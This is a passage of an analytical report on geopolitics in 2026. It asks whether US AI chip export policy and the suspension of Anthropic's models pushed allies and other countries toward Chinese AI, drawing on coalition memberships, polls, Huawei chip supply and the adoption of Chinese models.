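
The EU joined an American coalition in the same month as the suspension, which suggests that the suspension did not turn Europe away from American AI.

A senior Commission official travelled to the United States on 23 June to sign the Pax Silica declaration, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). The two models were still switched off. Brussels had been debating membership for weeks before the order, so the signature was not a response to it, but the Commission could have postponed the trip and did not.

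It did attach conditions. Agence Europe reported that the Commission considered the declaration not legally binding and believed it would not limit the EU's freedom to regulate. The Commission also planned to ask Washington to confirm that Europe would get advanced chips without any export restrictions. It believed an August 2025 agreement already guaranteed this, but that guarantee concerned chips, and Washington had just withdrawn an AI model.

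The EU began spending on its own capacity before the suspension. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of public and private money, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI models. In January 2026 EU governments adopted the legal basis for building them. Virkkunen's appeal that June was for measures the EU had not yet adopted. The main investment programme therefore can't be a response to the suspension. Von der Leyen also had reasons for it unrelated to fear of Washington, such as Europe's weak record in growing large technology companies.

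Much of this European capacity will also run on American parts. In the August 2025 agreement, the EU said it would buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt US security standards to stop the technology leaking, according to Asia Business Daily's *EU Appears to Agree with US to Block AI Chip Transfers*. Owning the data centres therefore won't end Europe's dependence on Washington. Europe has a better chance of reducing that dependence by developing its own models. Mistral, a French company, released one in October 2026 that outperforms some advanced Chinese models, according to *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026).

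Other allies and partners have signed up with Washington too. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Israel were in Pax Silica before the EU. India joined in February 2026, weeks after Washington agreed to cut its tariffs on Indian goods (Roy, 2026, *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*). The Italian outlet Startmag counted 24 member countries by the end of the June summit. By then Israel, once annoyed to be in Tier 2, had also signed a separate AI partnership with the United States. The *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026) presents that partnership as a cornerstone of Pax Silica.

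These signatures rule out a general break with the United States, but they are weak evidence of goodwill toward it. Joining a non-binding group commits a government to little, and a government that feels dependent on American chips has more reason to join than one that doesn't. India's case also shows how hard it is to separate AI from other issues, since tariffs and Russian oil were part of the same improvement in relations.

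Japan is perhaps the least dissatisfied US ally. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, told Chan and Tang that Japan remains closely aligned with the United States on advanced chips, trusted AI and standards, but won't reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

### Britain

Britain has stayed closer to the United States on AI than most of Europe has. After siding with Washington in Paris, it signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the Trump administration in September 2025, covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal. In December Washington suspended the deal to press for concessions on trade, including food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. Britain joined Pax Silica the same month.

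Britain's next large initiative came on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

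Burnham has chosen to make his proposal through the G20, where he needs the agreement of the United States as well as China. That suggests he is not breaking with Washington, despite what Kratsios had told the United Nations about global governance. The proposal is also consistent with Britain's objection in Paris that the declaration was too vague about governance and security. Britain disagrees with the United States about rules but still relies on American technology.

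Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argue that countries such as Britain and Germany have large economies and capable armed forces but no powerful frontier models of their own. These countries may have little choice but to align with the United States to get data centres and chips. Leicht and Winter-Levy told Chan and Tang that the countries' access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

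If that is right, continued cooperation is a poor measure of how allies feel. A British minister who was furious about the June suspension and one who thought it sensible would both have kept buying American AI. The argument also weakens the critics' case, because an ally with no alternative can be resentful without leaving. It can slowly reduce its dependence, but a programme to do so takes years to produce a chip or a competitive model.

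### What the polls measure

Public opinion is less constrained than government policy because voters can distrust Washington without consequence. The best international evidence comes from *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and surveyed Americans separately. It asked people how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. Across countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China.

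The United States was well behind the EU but ahead of China, which is evidence against the idea that people in allied countries already preferred China. But the median combines rich allies such as Germany, Japan and Australia with middle-income countries such as India, Indonesia and Nigeria, so it doesn't measure opinion in allied countries alone.

The Pew survey also doesn't measure opinion of the US pursuit of AI dominance. Pew finished the interviews almost three months before the White House published its AI Action Plan and more than a year before the Anthropic order. The question was about regulation, so a Swede might answer "not at all" because the United States has few laws on AI, without having any view on chip exports.

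People's general feelings about the US government probably explain a good part of their answers. The interviews spanned Trump's return to office and his tariff announcements in early April. In the same surveys, a median of 34% across the 24 countries had confidence in Trump to do the right thing in world affairs, close to the 37% who trusted the United States to regulate AI. Similar medians don't prove that the same people gave both answers. To isolate the effect of AI policy, a pollster would have to ask about a particular measure, such as the June suspension, and compare the answers with people's overall opinion of the United States.

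Chan and Tang report, without giving figures, that Pew's 2026 results show people in middle-income countries becoming more positive about China on AI and more trusting of it to regulate the technology. Most of America's treaty allies are rich, so this trend is weak evidence about allied opinion. It also doesn't show whether the United States has lost trust, because people who have started using free Chinese models may come to trust China more without trusting Washington any less.

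## Are other countries moving to Chinese AI, and is US policy the cause?

Chinese AI models have spread quickly outside China, but few Chinese AI chips have left the country. This counts against the claim that US restrictions push buyers toward China, because the US has mostly restricted chips.

### Huawei's chips

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Huawei has since expanded. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026.

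Even so, Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, reported that the company had recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT, one of its newest chips, by 60%. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is four-fifths as many chips as Kessler thought Huawei could make in all of 2025.

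The best-known foreign sale of Huawei's Ascend chips never happened. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, said Malaysia would be the first country to deploy Ascend servers nationwide, with 3,000 units by 2026. Sacks took the announcement as proof of his warnings about Chinese exports. Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without explanation, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

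Huawei has since looked more actively for foreign customers. In June 2026 the head of its Latin American cloud business said it was studying whether to use Ascend chips there, but gave no timeline (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). By September it was also exploring Malaysia and Egypt. On 30 November it began renting out Ascend 950 computing to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), which names no customers and gives no volumes. No large sale of the chips themselves outside China is publicly known.

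For now, supply seems to limit Chinese chip exports more than demand does. A company that can raise its prices by 60% at home has little commercial reason to ship chips to Brazil, although Beijing may want it to for political reasons. But the shortage also makes it hard to tell how much foreign demand there is. Bloomberg reported that in 2025 Huawei offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand, and that the United Arab Emirates showed little interest.

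American law may also hold down demand for Huawei's Ascend chips. On the day the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, it warned companies that using these chips could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. A foreign bank that buys from American suppliers has good reason to take the warning seriously.

### Chinese models

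Use of Chinese models has grown much faster. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, Chinese models, led by DeepSeek's, rose from less than 15% of usage to over 54% in the year to September 2026, according to CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026).

That is a huge change, but it covers only one marketplace. The figure excludes, for example, a bank that contracts directly with OpenAI and a ministry that runs DeepSeek on its own servers. Marketplace users are also unusually likely to shop around on price. The figure isn't limited to foreign countries, either. In an analysis OpenRouter published in late 2025, North American customers accounted for nearly half of the spending, so a good part of the shift may have taken place inside the United States.

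Download counts include downloads by government ministries. Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that Chinese developers had narrowly overtaken American ones over the previous year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, with about 17% of downloads against 16%. These data are now more than a year old, and automated systems often download the same file many times. The counts also leave out the closed models that the leading American companies sell, so they compare China's best models with America's second-best.

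Singapore is a clearer example of a deliberate choice. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on American open-weight models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released one based on Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained on text in 119 languages. AI Singapore was still using American models too, and had released a version based on Google's Gemma a few months earlier. It was free to use either, and Qwen handled the region's languages well.

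Chinese public money may also help spread Chinese AI in poorer countries. Chan and Tang cite AidData, an American research lab, which found Chinese official grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana are among the largest recipients. A project that "enables" AI could be a data centre or network that runs no Chinese model, so the count is a better measure of China's reach than of adoption. Eric Olander of the China-Global South Project, a research group, told CNN that Chinese AI could spread through the telecoms and cloud networks that Chinese companies already run in emerging markets. He thinks Huawei may profit more than DeepSeek.

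### American chips and Chinese models in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have taken American chips in bulk and still use Chinese models.

During Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the country could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own and to align its security rules with those of the US.

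The first licences for Gulf companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. Humain said that month that it planned to install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. Huawei could not have supplied close to that many, so advocates of exports can fairly count the Gulf as a market won for American chips.

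Gulf developers have still built on Chinese models. In September 2025, researchers in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model that they developed from China's Qwen and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. A year later, Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, Chan and Tang reported. Humain's chief had promised never to buy from Huawei, but that promise didn't cover other Chinese firms' software.

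The Gulf deals are a problem for both sides of the American debate. Humain had American chips when it picked a Chinese model, so a US refusal to sell it chips can't explain the choice. But Sacks and his allies expected buyers of American hardware to adopt the rest of the American stack, and Chinese open-weight models run well on Nvidia chips.

### Countries in both camps

WAICO began with 29 members in July 2026 and had 38 a month later, according to Stanciuc. Few of them left another group to join it. Founders such as Russia and Pakistan were never part of Pax Silica, and in August Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both.

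Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and three weeks later its AI minister was in Shanghai to sign the country up as a founding member of WAICO. It has reasons to join both. This year its government signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley", and local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Chan and Tang that "everyone is hedging."

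The State Department drafted its August letter to 35 countries in reaction to this. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the letter read, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it. There is still no public confirmation that the letter was sent.

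By October, though, the department was making the same demand openly. It told Chan and Tang that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging in initiatives with a competing vision. Kazakhstan had kept both memberships. The letter also can't explain much of WAICO's early growth, because Reuters revealed the letter only in mid-August, after most of the 38 members had joined.

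Indonesia belongs to WAICO but also wants to work with the United States. "We should be able to be part of both," said Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025 and is considering joining WAICO. If it joins, Washington will have to decide whether to expel it from Pax Silica, though it would much rather keep a financial centre and chipmaking hub. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls such states "swing countries" and argues that Beijing has to court them because it is building a coalition from scratch, whereas Washington already has a network of allies.

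### First responses to the November chip rule

The licence rule of November 2026 put real pressure on the five countries it singles out.

Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with Washington (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the effects on investment.

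Malaysia has the most to lose from the rule. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that the rule threatens projects that depend on Chinese customers. The damage began before the rule came out. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled. Investigations into smuggling were already worrying lenders by then.

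The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless told operators to comply. He promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements, but said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies be exported only to the United States. But he would not let Washington stop Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Anwar said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry. The condition he described covers chips leaving Malaysian factories, whereas the November rule covers chips arriving in Malaysian data centres, although the Straits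 Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents his statement as acceptance of the US chip rule.

Brazil's government said it was assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The restriction could affect a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy and private data centres that receive tax incentives, according to Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026).

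None of these governments responded by threatening to buy from Huawei. They may have thought Huawei had too few chips to make the threat believable, or they may have preferred Nvidia's chips. Two or three weeks is also far too short to arrange a new supply contract.

### Did American policy cause the shift?

The simplest account is that Washington refuses to sell to a buyer, who then turns to Chinese suppliers. This has certainly happened inside China. Rodrigo Balbontin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, argues in *Backfire* (2025) that export controls helped Huawei by pushing it to develop its own products. But Beijing's instruction to stop buying from Nvidia also contributed to this shift, and DeepSeek still trains its models largely on Nvidia chips.

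Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, disagrees with Balbontin about what the controls have achieved. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), he estimated that Huawei would produce only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and argued for keeping the controls. The shortages of 2026 support McGuire on the narrower question of whether Huawei can replace Nvidia abroad.

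There is little evidence that buyers outside China switched to Chinese AI after being refused American technology. Officials never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so it blocked no sales. Most countries faced no cap on American chips, and American models were on sale almost everywhere, during the year when Chinese models more than tripled their share on OpenRouter.

Buyers might still switch because they fear being refused later. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models is the event most likely to have had this effect, since it gave developers a reason to keep a model that nobody could switch off. Alberto Lemma of the think tank ODI Global told Chan and Tang that China's open approach lets countries rely less on the United States. If the suspension had a large effect, OpenRouter's weekly data should show use of Chinese models jumping in mid-June and staying high after access returned,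 with a bigger jump among foreign developers than American ones. The published comparison covers only the start and end of the year, so it can't show whether this happened.

US policy could also have changed what Chinese companies offer. CNN reports that chip controls, together with China's smaller capital markets, pushed Chinese developers towards open models to compete. A company without enough chips to serve millions of foreign customers can publish its model weights and let others supply the computing power. This is plausible, but chip shortages can't be the whole reason. Meta published the weights of its Llama models when it had plenty of chips, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that he published his models' weights for cultural reasons and to attract talent.

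If the controls did have this effect, US policy is partly responsible for the spread of Chinese AI, but not because it alienated other countries. The US aimed the controls at China years before it made dominance official policy, and a programmer in Jakarta can download the resulting models and still think well of the United States.

The remaining explanation is that Chinese models are cheap, open and good enough. American companies are the best test of this, since they were never in Tier 2 and have no reason to resent American export policy. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen because it was very good, fast and cheap. Olander similarly argues that developers in poorer countries may prefer a cheap Chinese model to a slightly better one that needs an expensive subscription and a foreign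 cloud.

The evidence suggests that price and quality best explain why people choose Chinese models. They account for the choices of Airbnb, AI Singapore and Humain, none of which had lost access to American technology when they chose a Chinese model. The controls may help explain why so many free Chinese models exist. Some foreign governments probably also want protection against Washington, but nobody has measured how many would have chosen differently without that worry. Aalok Mehta of CSIS says many countries don't want to pick a side because each technology stack has advantages and disadvantages.

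The November rule is the first proper test of whether buyers who are refused American chips switch to Chinese ones, because exporters now need licences. Huawei had announced the timetable for its overseas rental service in September, according to TechNode, so the service's opening eleven days after the rule took effect is weak evidence of a response to it. Better evidence of switching would be a Malaysian or Brazilian operator that applies for a licence, fails to get one and then signs with Huawei. The rule could also slow the spread of Chinese models, since it will hurt Chinese companies that train them on American chips in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

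Beijing could also slow the shift to Chinese AI. The Jerusalem Post reported that in August it was weighing restrictions on overseas access to some of China's leading models. Alibaba had already kept the weights of its largest Qwen model private in 2025. If Beijing restricted access, users who had downloaded copies would miss later versions, and those who rent access could lose it. AI Singapore could go back to Google's Gemma fairly easily, but a government that had built its public services on a Chinese cloud would find it much harder to switch.
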